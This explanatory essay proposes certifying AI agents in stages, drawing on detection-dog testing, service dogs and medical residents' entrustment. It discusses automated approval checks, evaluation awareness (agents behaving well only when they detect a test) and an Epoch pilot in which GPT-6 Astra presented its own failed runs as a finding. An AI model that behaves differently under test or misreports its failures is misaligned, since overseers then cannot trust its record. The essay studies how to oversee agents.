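# Animal and trainee certification as models for authorizing AI agents in stages

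## What staged certification is and why it is proposed for AI agents

Staged certification is a way of deciding how much a worker may do without supervision. The worker passes a test, works under supervision for a while, and gets more freedom as good results build up. Police forces use it for dogs, hospitals for junior doctors, and trades for apprentices. For AI agents, it would have to settle what evidence is enough to let a system act without human approval. For example, suppose an online shop has an AI system that reads customers' complaints and drafts refunds, and a clerk approves each draft before any money moves. Waiting for the clerk now slows the process down, so the manager wants the system to issue refunds by itself.

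The manager already has the clerk's approval record, but even 970 approvals in the last 1,000 drafts would not show that the system is ready, because the clerk may have stopped reading the drafts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of the permission requests it shows them, and the company suspects that many of them click through by reflex. So the manager needs a test for which someone knows the right answers, and a way to limit the damage in the meantime.

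### Certificates, licences and permissions

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools or accounts, rather than only answering questions. A system that can send a shop's refunds is an agent in this sense, unlike a chatbot that only explains the refund policy. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) similarly distinguishes short, self-contained chats from agents that work independently for minutes or hours on a delegated task.

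Authorization is permission to take a given kind of action, with or without a human's approval of each case. The refund agent is already authorized to draft. Whether it should be authorized to do more depends only partly on its capability. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can choose how far an agent acts without its user, separately from how capable it is. For example, a developer can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or let a program that can only call a calculator run unsupervised.

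A certificate is a statement by an examiner that a worker, team or system met a stated standard on a stated test. A licence is legal permission to do work that the law otherwise forbids. People confuse the two because a licence often depends on a certificate. In driving, for example, an examiner certifies that a learner drove safely on a certain morning, and the state relies on that certificate to let the learner drive alone. If police later catch the driver drunk, the driver can lose the licence, but the certificate is still true because the learner did drive safely that morning.

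The refund agent probably needs no licence, because shops are generally free to pay refunds by software. The manager would give it an authorization, and a certificate would be one reason to do so. An agent that renewed prescriptions would also face a legal barrier, because the law reserves that work for people with a licence.

Certificates and licences each have a scope, which is the set of tasks, settings and limits they cover. An example is "refunds of up to $50 on clothing, for domestic orders". A tier is one step in a ladder of permissions, defined by what the agent may do and how closely a human supervises it.

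Configuration, the last of the basic terms, has no close equivalent in the certification of dogs or doctors. It means the whole deployed agent: model version, instructions, tools, permissions and surrounding software. If someone adds a line to the instructions about keeping loyal customers happy, the agent may start paying claims it used to refuse, even though the model has not changed.

### The pattern in five steps

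Staged certification differs a good deal from trade to trade, but the same sequence runs through most of it. For the refund agent it would go roughly like this:

1. **Define the task.** The manager writes down which refunds the agent is to decide and what counts as an error. Paying a false claim is one kind of error and refusing a good claim is another, and the shop may mind one much more than the other.
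2. **Test performance.** An examiner gives the agent cases with known answers, some of them fraudulent, and fixes the pass mark beforehand.
3. **Allow supervised work.** The agent decides real claims of up to $50, and the clerk checks every decision before the money goes out.
4. **Widen the scope.** If the results hold up, the manager raises the limit to $200, or lets the clerk check one decision in twenty. A move to a tier with more freedom is a promotion.
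5. **Test again or withdraw.** The agent sits the test again after a fixed time or after a change, which is recertification. If its results get worse, the manager moves it back to a tier with less freedom (a demotion) or takes it off the work.

The test alone would not justify much trust in the agent, because it is short and its cases are invented. Supervised work adds cases that nobody thought to include. Restrictions on early work limit the losses from mistakes. With a $50 cap per refund and 200 refunds a day, the shop can lose at most $10,000 a day in false payments, and the manager can decide in advance whether that is bearable.

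Certification of drug-detection dogs closely follows this pattern. Dog and handler train as a team, find hidden samples in front of an examiner, and then do the kinds of search they trained for. Many forces retest them every year.

A medical resident is a doctor training in a specialty, usually in a hospital. Senior doctors at first stand beside the resident during a procedure, later stay within call, and eventually let the resident do it with very little oversight. They decide when to reduce supervision based on how the resident's earlier procedures went.

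An apprentice electrician starts on simpler and safer jobs, with a qualified electrician close by. In many places, the apprentice can then earn a licence by working enough hours and passing an exam, and the authorities can revoke it.

Dog handlers rely heavily on the test, hospitals on supervised practice, and the trades on restricting what a beginner may work on.

### Why behaviour is the evidence

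In all three fields, examiners have to infer competence and good intent from behaviour because they have no better evidence. No brain scan shows whether a spaniel will find cocaine in a lorry, or whether a surgeon will stay calm when an artery tears or admit a mistake afterwards. Examiners can question the surgeon, but answers in an oral examination are also behaviour.

The owner of an AI agent is in much the same position. Engineers can inspect every number inside a model, but researchers can explain only in part how those numbers produce a decision, and nobody can tell from them whether the agent will refuse a forged receipt. The problem does not go away as models improve, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Staged certification is attractive because it has never depended on seeing inside the worker. It would let the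 manager decide whether the agent may handle refunds without first settling whether it understands what a refund is.

Feng and colleagues propose a form of certification for AI in which an independent body would issue "autonomy certificates" to developers, so that other developers and other agents know how a given agent behaves. The certificate would mainly describe how far an agent acts without its user, whereas a dog's certificate records that the dog did a particular job to a particular standard. A shop manager needs to know that as well.

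The analogy is imperfect here too, because examiners have known many dogs and many doctors but have much less experience with AI agents. That experience lets them use a short test to get a fair idea of what a dog or doctor who passes will be like next month. For an AI agent, the same number of correct answers may support a weaker conclusion.

### How much agents already do alone

This matters because companies have begun to let AI agents act without a person reviewing every action. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic started switching new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans to a mode in which an automated check, instead of the user, reviews each action. The check blocks risky actions and lets safe ones proceed. In late October, the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back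 to asking the user, which is in effect a small automatic demotion. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Users had already been giving AI agents more freedom. In Claude Code, the typical stretch of work without a human lasts only about 45 seconds, but The Decoder reports from Anthropic's data that the longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady and did not jump when new models came out, so better models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some of it probably came from people getting used to the agent and letting it run longer, without a test to show that it was ready.

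By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had worked less in total than people. OpenAI uses a trainee's title for one of its goals, an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and it considers that goal reached. Of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half still needed at least one human intervention.

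OpenAI's November figures show that its agents' performance varies widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model). An authorization for "research work" would cover both kinds of task, which is a good argument for limiting each authorization to a narrower set of tasks.

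The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled people first do each task, and the time they take is used as the measure of its difficulty. METR then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, or 80%. People often mistake it for the time an agent can spend working alone. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports the headline result that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this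 length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

A manager could easily infer too much from that. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success but not for 99%, because measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones. An agent that is right 80% of the time gets 200 refunds wrong in every thousand. An average also doesn't show which tasks the agent fails. GPT-5, an older model, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks close to that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The manager can't tell from the horizon alone which third refunds belong to.

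The tests are also tidier than most jobs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, a task that calls for judgement, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares estimates derived from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, and for the same models, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models at the start of September, the benchmark estimate is 26.7 hours, and Naam's ratios imply about twelve minutes of real work at OpenAI and nine at Google. These ratios are rough, because Naam reconstructed the estimates from a general index of capability and some of what employees ask of an agent may be impossible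 for anyone, but a gap would remain even if the ratios were ten times too large.

The manager therefore needs a test on the shop's own work, and Epoch AI, a research group, has run something very similar. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models the group's regular tasks and graded the results by the standard its staff must meet. The best models satisfied 65% of the requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented those failures as a finding about the models under study. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the standard.

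One task had the opposite result. Claude Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch removed chart-making from the test and now partly automates it. This was a smaller version of the refund decision, in that an employer tested a narrow task against its own standard and handed part of it over without any theory of how the model works internally.

### Where the comparison may break

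Epoch's chart-maker is an easy case because a bad chart does little harm and a colleague will probably notice it. When mistakes could do more harm, four differences between software and animal or human trainees begin to matter.

The first difference is that an AI agent can be copied. The refund agent may run as three hundred copies on a busy afternoon, while a police dog is a single animal. If a customer finds wording that gets a false claim through one copy, it is likely to work on all of them. An error that many copies make together because they have the same flaw is called a shared failure. Hospital residents also make mistakes, but they seldom all make the same one on the same day.

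Agents also change faster than dogs are retested, which is usually once a year. The supplier may replace the model or a colleague may edit the instructions, so an agent that passed in March may be running in a different configuration by June. If the length of tasks agents can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold in a year.

Another difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. An agent that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently when it handles real money. Medical residents also know when they are being examined, but their supervisors see them work for years, including on overnight shifts.

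Finally, a resident knows that falsifying a record can end a career, whereas an agent has no career, savings or liberty to lose. Demotion takes a faulty agent off the work, but the manager cannot count on the threat of demotion to keep the agent careful beforehand. The same is true of dogs, and when a police dog bites the wrong person, the handler and the force have to answer for it.

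## The performance test: how police and service dogs are certified

Police dog work relies more on the performance test than medicine or the trades do, so a lot depends on how examiners design and score it.

The United States has no single compulsory test for police dogs. Private associations and agencies certify dogs by their own rules, and *Explosive detection canines in the field* (Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues, 2025) describes how experts have tried to unify those rules. A working group called SWGDOG wrote guidelines between 2004 and 2014. A federal forensic science body, OSAC, then took over the work, and the American Academy of Forensic Sciences now publishes the results as ANSI/ASB standards.

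### From selection to retest

The process starts with choosing a dog, which the AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Detection Canine Selection, Kenneling, and Healthcare* covers separately from training. Trainers generally want a dog that will keep hunting for a hidden toy long after most dogs lose interest. Karpinsky and colleagues note that this drive is associated with success in detection, but that an overexcited dog may pant, which interferes with sniffing.

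Training and testing for bomb dogs follow the AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Training and Certification of Canine Detection of Explosives* (2021). The dog learns to detect at least six families of explosives from real samples, and to signal a find passively, for example by sitting, because scratching at a bomb could set it off. The handler learns to recognise how their dog's behaviour changes when it catches a smell it was trained to find. Handlers also study cognitive bias.

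The test for an ordinary bomb dog has at least four parts: luggage or parcels, rooms, vehicles, and one more, such as an aircraft or an open field. The luggage part uses at least ten bags. If there are exactly ten, two contain explosives and the team has two minutes. The room part uses at least three rooms, with at most one sample in each, and at least one room is blank, with nothing for the dog to find. The handler doesn't know the number or location of the samples. Without blank rooms, a handler could keep searching each room until the dog alerted to something.

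The standard also limits how familiar the team can be with the test. The examiner must not routinely train the team, and the samples should not come from the team's training stock. If anyone passes on details of the test, the team loses its certification.

A certificate lasts up to a year, during which the team must train for at least 16 hours a month. A team that fails must complete a documented plan to correct the problem before it tries again.

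### What the pass mark measures

The explosives standard asks for a find rate of at least 90% and a false-alert rate of at most 10%. SWGDOG's *General Guidelines* (2006) show how to calculate them:

- **Find rate** = samples found ÷ samples hidden. A team that finds nine of ten scores 90%.
- **False-alert rate** = alerts on items without a sample ÷ items without a sample. If 20 of 24 suitcases are clean and the dog alerts on one of the clean ones, the rate is 5%.

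A warehouse has no countable items, so the guidelines instead allow at most one false alert per search area.

These percentages are less informative than they look, because the tests are short. In a ten-bag search with two samples, one miss gives a find rate of 50% and one false alert gives a false-alert rate of 12.5%, so a team must make no mistakes to pass. If each bag were an independent trial, a team with a true find rate of exactly 90% and a true false-alert rate of exactly 10% would pass this part only about 35% of the time. A team that found just 80% of samples but had a false-alert rate of 5% would pass about 42% of the time, so ten bags are too few to distinguish these teams reliably.

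Other certifying bodies set different passing standards. USPCA, a police dog association, passes a team that finds five of six samples, or 83%. Under IPCA's rules (2025), a team may fail for a single false alert. The AAFS Standards Board's draft *Standard for Training and Certification of Canine Detection of Illicit Drugs* (2025) would allow one mistake in total across the required searches, which include six rooms, at least two of them blank. So an outsider who hears that a dog "is certified" doesn't learn much without knowing which test it passed.

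### The handler is part of what the test measures

A detection certificate names one dog and one handler, so a handler who works with two dogs must pass with each of them. In *Insights from the field*, a study of handlers' views, one handler says a gun fires the same way for anyone, but a dog will not give its full effort to a stranger. The handler also makes the final decision, so the team can miss an explosive even when the dog smells it and changes its behaviour, if the handler doesn't notice the change.

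A handler can also lead the dog to the wrong answer through unintentional signals, known as cueing. The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. *How the Clever Hans Effect Leads to Errors in Canine Scent Detection*, in the IAABC Foundation Journal, explains that Hans could perform only when he could see the face of someone who knew the answer. Oskar Pfungst, the psychologist who discovered this, could not suppress his own signals even once he knew about them, which suggests that a handler's good intentions are not much protection against cueing.

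Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) tested for the effect in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*. They recruited 18 law-enforcement teams that searched for drugs, explosives or both. Each team made eight short searches, two in each of four rooms of a church. According to Scientific American's *Handlers' Beliefs Can Influence Bomb Dog Alerts*, the researchers told the handlers that each room might hold up to three target scents, and that red paper sometimes marked their location. None of the rooms contained a target scent. One room was untouched, one had red paper, one had hidden sausage as a decoy, and one had both paper and sausage.

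Every alert was therefore false, and the teams made 225 of them in 144 searches. According to an extract from the study in Drug Policy Facts' *Drug Detection Dogs*, the total number of alerts did not differ between the rooms, but their location did. The teams made more alerts at spots marked with paper than at spots where decoys interested the dogs, so the handlers' beliefs influenced the result more than the dogs' interest did.

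The figure of 225 is not a normal error rate, because the researchers had deceived the handlers. They also used no real samples, so the study did not measure how well the same teams could find something. Some handlers may have cued their dogs to alert, and others may have called an alert that the dog never gave, but the study did not record the dogs' behaviour closely enough to distinguish the two. The difference hardly matters to someone whose car the police are about to search, but it matters to a trainer because the two problems have different remedies.

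DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) tried a more realistic setup in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*. Twenty professional teams and 39 sport teams searched two areas with one sample each, then a blank third area. The researchers told about half the handlers that there were exactly two samples and told the rest nothing. In the blank area, 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the sport teams gave a false alert, and knowing the number of samples made no clear difference.

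That result counts somewhat against a strong effect of handlers' beliefs, but the experiment may not have changed those beliefs much. Handlers who knew the number of samples later reported about the same expectation of finding something in the third area as handlers who didn't. In a second experiment, 53 of the teams did about equally well whether the experimenter watched them or faced the wall, but the experimenter knew where the sample was in both cases.

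The explosives standard defines a double-blind test more strictly, as one in which nobody present, including the handler and the examiner, may know the right answer. It recommends, but does not require, that one part of the certification be double-blind and that the team take such a test every six months. The other parts can be single-blind, with the examiner knowing where the samples are. In 2019, a commenter on the AAFS Standards Board's general standard for detection dogs asked for 60–75% of the test to be double-blind, and the board published the reply that this was "not logistically feasible". Double-blind tests are certainly awkward to run, since someone has to hide the samples and then leave, and it is a safety problem if the examiner doesn't know where a live explosive is, but these difficulties don't make a single-blind test any more informative.

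### How well trained dogs do

*Efficacy of drug detection by fully-trained police dogs* (Jezierski et al., 2014), a study from Poland, is one of the larger studies of drug dogs. It analysed 1,219 searches by 164 police dogs whose handlers did not know where the drugs were. The dogs indicated the right place in 87.7% of searches and a wrong place in 5.3%. In the remaining 7.0%, they failed to find the sample within ten minutes. These results are good evidence that trained dogs detect drugs.

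The dogs' accuracy varied widely by setting. They were right about 83% of the time in rooms, even unfamiliar ones, but only 63.5% of the time around the outside of cars and 57.9% inside them. They also made more false alerts and fewer finds in police examinations than in the last stage of training. Because these searches had a sample to find, the 5.3% does not show how often a dog would alert in a car with no drugs in it, which is the figure that matters most to an innocent driver.

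Karpinsky and colleagues tested 56 working teams against the explosives standard at three sites in the United States. None of the 54 teams that completed at least one full day would have passed. The best team found 88% of the samples with a false-alert rate of 6%, just short of the standard, and only seven others found more than 70%. Heat, tiredness and nerves, among other factors, may have made the results worse than usual. Four of the six explosives are also hard to obtain, so some teams may encounter them only once or twice a year.

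At the first site, the researchers sealed the parcels with tape, as a bomber presumably would. The teams found one of the explosives 5% of the time on the first day and 67% on the second. Many handlers explained that they normally trained with unsealed boxes. The smell of Sharpie pens, which trainers use to label sample containers, caused the most false alerts, and the anti-static bags in which they store explosives also caused many. Some dogs had probably learned the smells of training materials along with the smell of explosives. According to FIU News' *New study reveals gaps in bomb sniffing dog training resources*, dogs treat the search as a game and look for "cheats" that lead to the reward.

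In the same study, Karpinsky and colleagues also ran searches that imitated real deployments, and teams that did well on the standard searches usually did well on these. The eight best teams averaged 79% on the standard searches and 86% on the realistic ones, while those at the bottom averaged 25% and 29%. So the test does seem to sort good teams from bad ones. The evidence would be stronger if the searches had been double-blind, since an examiner could have given hints in both kinds of search.

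Results from one task may not carry over to another, even for the same dog. *Initial trail selection in mantrailing dogs under double-blind field conditions* reports that mantrailing dogs, which follow the scent of a particular person, often followed a trail for a long way but did no better than chance when they had to choose the right person's trail from several. Dogs can tell people apart by smell in the laboratory, but these teams could not do so reliably at the start of a real trail.

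### Why a good dog is often wrong about a car

Suppose a team performs exactly at the pass mark. It alerts to 90% of the cars that contain drugs and to 10% of the cars that don't. Suppose too that 5% of the cars it checks contain drugs. Out of 1,000 cars:

- 50 contain drugs, and the dog alerts to 45 of them.
- 950 do not, and the dog alerts to 95 of those.

The dog alerts 140 times and is right 45 times, which is 32%. About two out of three alerts lead officers to search a car with no drugs in it, even though nothing has gone wrong with the dog. In symbols, where *p* is the share of cars with drugs, the chance that an alert is right is

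0.9*p* ÷ (0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)).

If *p* is 1%, the chance that an alert is correct falls to 8%. If it is 20%, the share of loaded bags in the luggage test, the chance rises to 69%. A dog's alerts can therefore be correct much more often in certification than on the road, even if the dog and handler perform equally well in both. The alert is still useful, since it raises the chance of drugs from 5% to 32%, and only five of the 860 cars the dog passes over contain any. But whether 32% justifies a search is a legal question that certification cannot resolve.

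Records from real searches are broadly consistent with this. In a 2006 review, the Ombudsman of New South Wales in Australia reported that police found drugs in only about a quarter of the searches that followed a dog's alert. In *United States v. Bentley* (2015), a federal appeals court considered a dog called Lex, whose alerts led to drugs about 60% of the time. But Lex alerted on 93% of the occasions when officers called on him. If both figures describe the same stops, at least 55% of the vehicles officers suspected contained drugs, so an alert from Lex raised the chance by about four percentage points at most.

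An alert with no find is not always a mistake, because the smell may linger after the drugs have gone. SWGDOG and the later standards therefore bar unconfirmed results from counting in judgments of a team's proficiency, though confirmed finds may count. This is defensible for any single alert, but over a career it produces a lopsided record, because confirmed finds count for the dog and alerts with no find never count against it. It would be fairer to keep all the results and compare teams that do similar work. If one team's alerts come up empty twice as often as those of other teams on the same roads, lingering smells are unlikely to explain the difference.

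### Florida v. Harris

In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court had to decide how much a certificate proves. A sheriff's officer had stopped Clayton Harris's truck, and a dog named Aldo alerted at the door handle. The officer searched the truck and found ingredients for making methamphetamine, but none of the drugs that Aldo was trained to detect. While Harris was out on bail, the same officer stopped him again. Aldo alerted again, but the officer found nothing of interest.

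Florida's highest court had required the state to produce a range of evidence about a dog's reliability, including its record of field alerts after which police found nothing. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement as too rigid. If a genuine organisation has certified a dog after testing it in a controlled setting, a court may presume that its alert gives probable cause, the level of suspicion that police need to search a car. A court may presume the same if the dog was tested in a recent training course. The defendant can still dispute the presumption, for instance by showing that the test was lax or that the handler cued the dog.

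The Court preferred controlled tests because field records are hard to interpret. Police rarely learn about the drugs a dog missed, and when a search finds nothing, the dog may have alerted to a lingering smell. But the decision leaves the quality of the test largely to whoever runs it. Critics object that certifying bodies differ widely and that many tests do little to expose handlers cueing their dogs. The draft drug standard says that the training programmes it describes "have not been validated", because no validated ones exist. It also says that an alert alone is not enough to charge someone.

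Harris's case shows that a certificate can be a poor match for the work it supports. Aldo had earned his certificate with a different handler, and it had expired the year before the stop. The Court relied instead on Aldo's later training with his new handler. Under the forensic standards, the certificate would not have counted as evidence of this team's ability.

Defendants can argue that the handler cued the dog, but this is hard to prove. The Animal Legal & Historical Center describes courts that rejected such arguments because perhaps only the handler can reliably say whether the dog alerted. That makes the person accused of the error the main witness to whether it happened. A double-blind test would give the court better evidence. Without one, the dog's field record is some of the best evidence a defendant has, and since *Harris* courts have given that record less weight. One appeals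 court has accepted a dog whose alerts were right 43% of the time.

### Service dogs: good manners and refusal

Courts give a lot of weight to a police dog's certificate, but the Americans with Disabilities Act does not require a service dog to have one. Under the Act, a service dog is a dog trained to do particular work for a person with a disability, and the owner may be the trainer. A shop or restaurant may ask whether the person needs the dog because of a disability and what the dog has learned to do, but it may not demand papers. It can tell the owner to remove a dog that is out of control or not housebroken.

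The law thus relies on how the dog behaves at the time. This is reasonable because a badly behaved dog in a restaurant is easy to spot and usually does little damage before someone removes it, while compulsory certificates would burden many disabled people. The argument would be much weaker for bomb dogs, because nobody notices that a dog has missed a bomb until it explodes.

Many training schools test their dogs anyway. Assistance Dogs International, which accredits such schools, has a public access test that takes the dog and its owner through an ordinary outing. The dog must get out of a car calmly, walk through a building, ignore food and sudden noises, and lie quietly in a restaurant. The test checks that the dog is safe and unobtrusive and that its owner can control it. Schools have to assess separately whether the dog can do its job, such as fetching medicine or warning of a seizure.

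Schools also reject many dogs before the final test. Roughly half of the dogs that start guide or service training never graduate, mostly because of fear, distractibility or poor health. Schools have therefore observed each graduate for months, and the short outing at the end is only a small part of the evidence.

Guide dogs also learn to disobey, which is rare in animal training. A blind owner listens to the traffic, decides when to cross and says "forward". If a car is coming, the dog must stay where it is or block the way. Trainers teach this with staged near misses, in which a colleague drives at the pair while the trainer gives the command. Schools call this intelligent disobedience. It covers only a short list of dangers, such as traffic and sudden drops, and the owner still decides where to go.

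Guide dogs learn to resist their owners' mistakes, which is almost the reverse of the cueing Lit and colleagues found, where teams' alerts followed the handler's mistaken belief. This suggests that trainers can teach a dog some independence from its handler if they practise it deliberately, and that examiners can then test for it. The test should include safe commands as well as dangerous ones, because a dog that refused every command would pass a test of only dangerous ones but be useless as a guide.

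### A better test for the refund agent

The manager from the refund example could borrow several methods from the dog examiners, starting with the blank rooms, which here would be honest claims. If most claims in the test are fraudulent, an agent that refuses nearly everything will score well. The test therefore needs plenty of honest claims, and the manager should count honest claims refused separately from fraudulent claims paid. If 5% of claims are fraudulent and the agent flags 90% of those but also 10% of honest claims, about two out of three customers it accuses will be innocent, as with the drivers. Some cases should also include an order the agent ought to refuse, such as a supervisor's message to pay a claim plainly over the limit.

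Incidental features of the test cases may also reveal the answers, as the Sharpie pens did. If a colleague makes all the forged receipts with the same software, the agent may learn to spot that software and miss forgeries made in other ways. The manager can reduce the risk by having someone prepare genuine and forged receipts in the same way, and by keeping the answers from the clerk who works with the agent during the test. Neither precaution fully addresses the risk that a model recognises it is being tested.

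If the clerk will go on checking some decisions, the examiner should test the agent and clerk together, because a clerk who trusts the agent too much will let its errors through. The certificate should then name the agent's configuration and how the clerk supervises it. A good result with a clerk who reads every receipt is weak evidence of how the same agent would do with a clerk who reads one in twenty.

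Officers generally can't search cars at random to find out what their dogs missed in the field, but the shop's manager can pick random claims, both paid and refused, and have someone investigate them thoroughly. Some cases will stay unclear, as they do with dogs, but a few hundred of these checks would give the manager a rough estimate of the two error rates on real claims and of how common fraud is.

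## Supervised practice: how medical residents earn independence

An examiner watches a detection dog for a few searches, and the force then relies on the result for up to a year. A medical resident, by contrast, treats patients for several years with senior doctors nearby, so the people who decide how much independence to give the resident can draw on hundreds of ordinary working days. It is hard to turn all that evidence into a decision.

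Hospitals traditionally judged residents' readiness mostly by whether they had served the required years. But people who train for the same length of time end up at different levels, as the Dutch education researcher Olle ten Cate explains in *Competency-Based Postgraduate Medical Education* (2017). If every graduate must reach the same standard, the length of training has to vary. From the 1990s, medical bodies in Canada and the United States listed the qualities a doctor needs, but some, such as ethical conduct toward patients, were hard to measure and had little connection to any particular task. In 2005, ten Cate proposed judging trainees on specific parts of a doctor's work.

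### Handing over one piece of work

An entrustable professional activity, or EPA, is a unit of professional work that a supervisor can hand over to a trainee who has shown the competence to do it alone. *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity* (Ten Cate and Taylor, 2020) gives "Managing patients with cataract" as a full-sized example. A tiny one would be a student nurse taking a patient's temperature and entering it in the record, provided nobody checks it afterwards. If a supervisor always reviews a student's diagnosis before anyone acts on it, the student gets good practice, but the supervisor has not handed over the work. By this standard, a refund agent has no responsibility yet if the clerk must review every draft before it is used, however many drafts the agent has written.

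An entrustable professional activity (EPA) is a piece of work, such as removing gallbladders, whereas a competency is a quality of a person, such as good communication. Removing a gallbladder takes manual skill, but the surgeon also has to decide whether to operate and perhaps talk the choice through with the patient. Supervisors who judge the whole job can see whether a trainee combines these abilities, which separate scores for each would not show.

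Ten Cate and Taylor recommend writing a description of each activity that covers what the permission includes and excludes, what could go wrong for the patient, what evidence the trainee needs, how much supervision the programme expects at each stage, and how long the permission lasts if the trainee stops doing the work. "Give or receive a patient handover" is a poor title for an activity because it doesn't make clear whether a trainee with the permission is ready to do both.

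Hospitals give permission for one activity at a time because a medical licence covers far more work than any one teacher can observe. A resident may be ready to treat common infections alone long before they are ready to manage tumours, so a single permission for everything would come too late for the infections or too early for the tumours. Even a narrow permission may not hold in a new setting. Ten Cate and Taylor describe an obstetrics resident who is allowed to manage complex deliveries unsupervised in a general hospital, but who may need closer supervision again for a while after moving to a referral centre that takes only highly complex patients.

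### One activity through five levels

The usual scale has five levels of supervision. *Learning Analytics of a National Entrustable Professional Activities Platform* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Taiwan applies it to residents in ear, nose and throat surgery, who train for five years. The national framework lists 12 activities, such as assessing and managing patients who are bleeding from the nose, mouth or throat, and sets a target level for each activity in each year.

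| Level | What the resident may do | Target year for bleeding patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch | None (starting point) |
| 2 | Do the work with a supervisor in the room | Year 1 |
| 3 | Do the work with a supervisor quickly available | Years 2 and 3 |
| 4 | Do the work unsupervised | Year 4 |
| 5 | Supervise more junior trainees | Year 5 |

A new resident learning to treat severe nosebleeds starts at level 1 by watching. A written test or practice on a model can show whether the resident knows the steps. That is enough evidence to let them try at level 2, because the supervisor is in the room and can take over. The supervisor also sees the whole treatment, including how the resident finds the source of the bleeding and deals with a frightened patient.

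Before leaving the room, the supervisor needs some idea of how the resident would handle cases that have not come up yet. Ten Cate and Taylor recommend a structured conversation to find out whether the resident knows what to do, has the background knowledge, understands the risks, and has a plan for an unusual patient or a complication. Here the supervisor might ask what the resident would do if the patient took blood thinners or the bleeding restarted after treatment.

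At level 3, nobody sees the whole treatment, so the evidence is less direct. The supervisor can listen to the resident's account, read the notes, see how patients recover and ask the nurses. Moving to level 4 requires more evidence, because nobody will be close enough to correct a mistake in time. The observations should cover a representative range of patients and show that the resident consistently does the work well. At level 5, the resident decides how closely to watch a beginner.

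There is no general rule for how many observations are enough. For most of its smaller activities, the medical school in Utrecht asks for two recent satisfactory observations and two recent satisfactory conversations before a student works with a supervisor only nearby. Some procedures need far more practice. The customary minimum for doctors learning colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, was 140 supervised procedures, but in a study cited by Ten Cate and Taylor, it took 500 before every trainee reached a 90% success rate. A fixed count can therefore promote slow learners much too early, as can relying on years served.

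### Who decides, and what they judge

Supervisors make many small entrustment decisions during a working day. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a senior medical student who is about to question a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervisor must decide whether to sit in or hear the student's account afterwards. If the patient were a 49-year-old man who also had chest pain, the same supervisor might well sit in, because a missed diagnosis could be fatal even though the student is just as able. Decisions like this apply to one patient on one day and also depend on how urgent the task is and who is free.

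Lasting permission, by contrast, normally comes from a competence committee, a group of senior doctors who review the trainee's whole record. Because they are deciding whether the resident may see such patients alone from now on, they should have several kinds of evidence from several observers. Ten Cate and Taylor warn against just adding up scores, which they have seen damage both learning and the quality of decisions. But *Ward rounds in internal medicine* acknowledges that there is no agreed standard for checking a committee's judgement, so two committees could reasonably reach different answers about the same resident.

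The form supervisors fill in can also affect the result. *A collective case study of supervision and competence judgments* distinguishes scales on which supervisors record what they did ("I had to perform the procedure") from scales on which they judge what the trainee could do next. The two can easily differ, because a supervisor may stay in the room or leave for reasons that have little to do with the resident, such as a quiet ward or another patient's collapse. A committee needs to predict what the resident can do next, and *Entrustable professional activities* (2024) accordingly treats entrustment as a decision about the future rather than a report on past performance.

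Predicting how someone will work alone requires judging more than their skill. Ten Cate and Taylor list five features that make a trainee trustworthy: agency (taking initiative), reliability, integrity, capability and humility. *Core Entrustable Professional Activities for Entering Residency* (Amiel, Ryan and colleagues, 2022) reports that ten American medical schools that tried out EPAs used a shorter list of discernment, truthfulness and conscientiousness.

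Honesty matters because once supervisors leave the room, much of what they know about the patient comes from the resident. If a resident writes down an examination that never took place, the supervisor may approve a dangerous plan, and the committee may later count the case as a success. Knowing when to ask for help also matters, because at level 3 a supervisor is available but can help only if the resident calls. Ten Cate and Taylor suggest asking trainees, "what will you do when you don't know what to do?"

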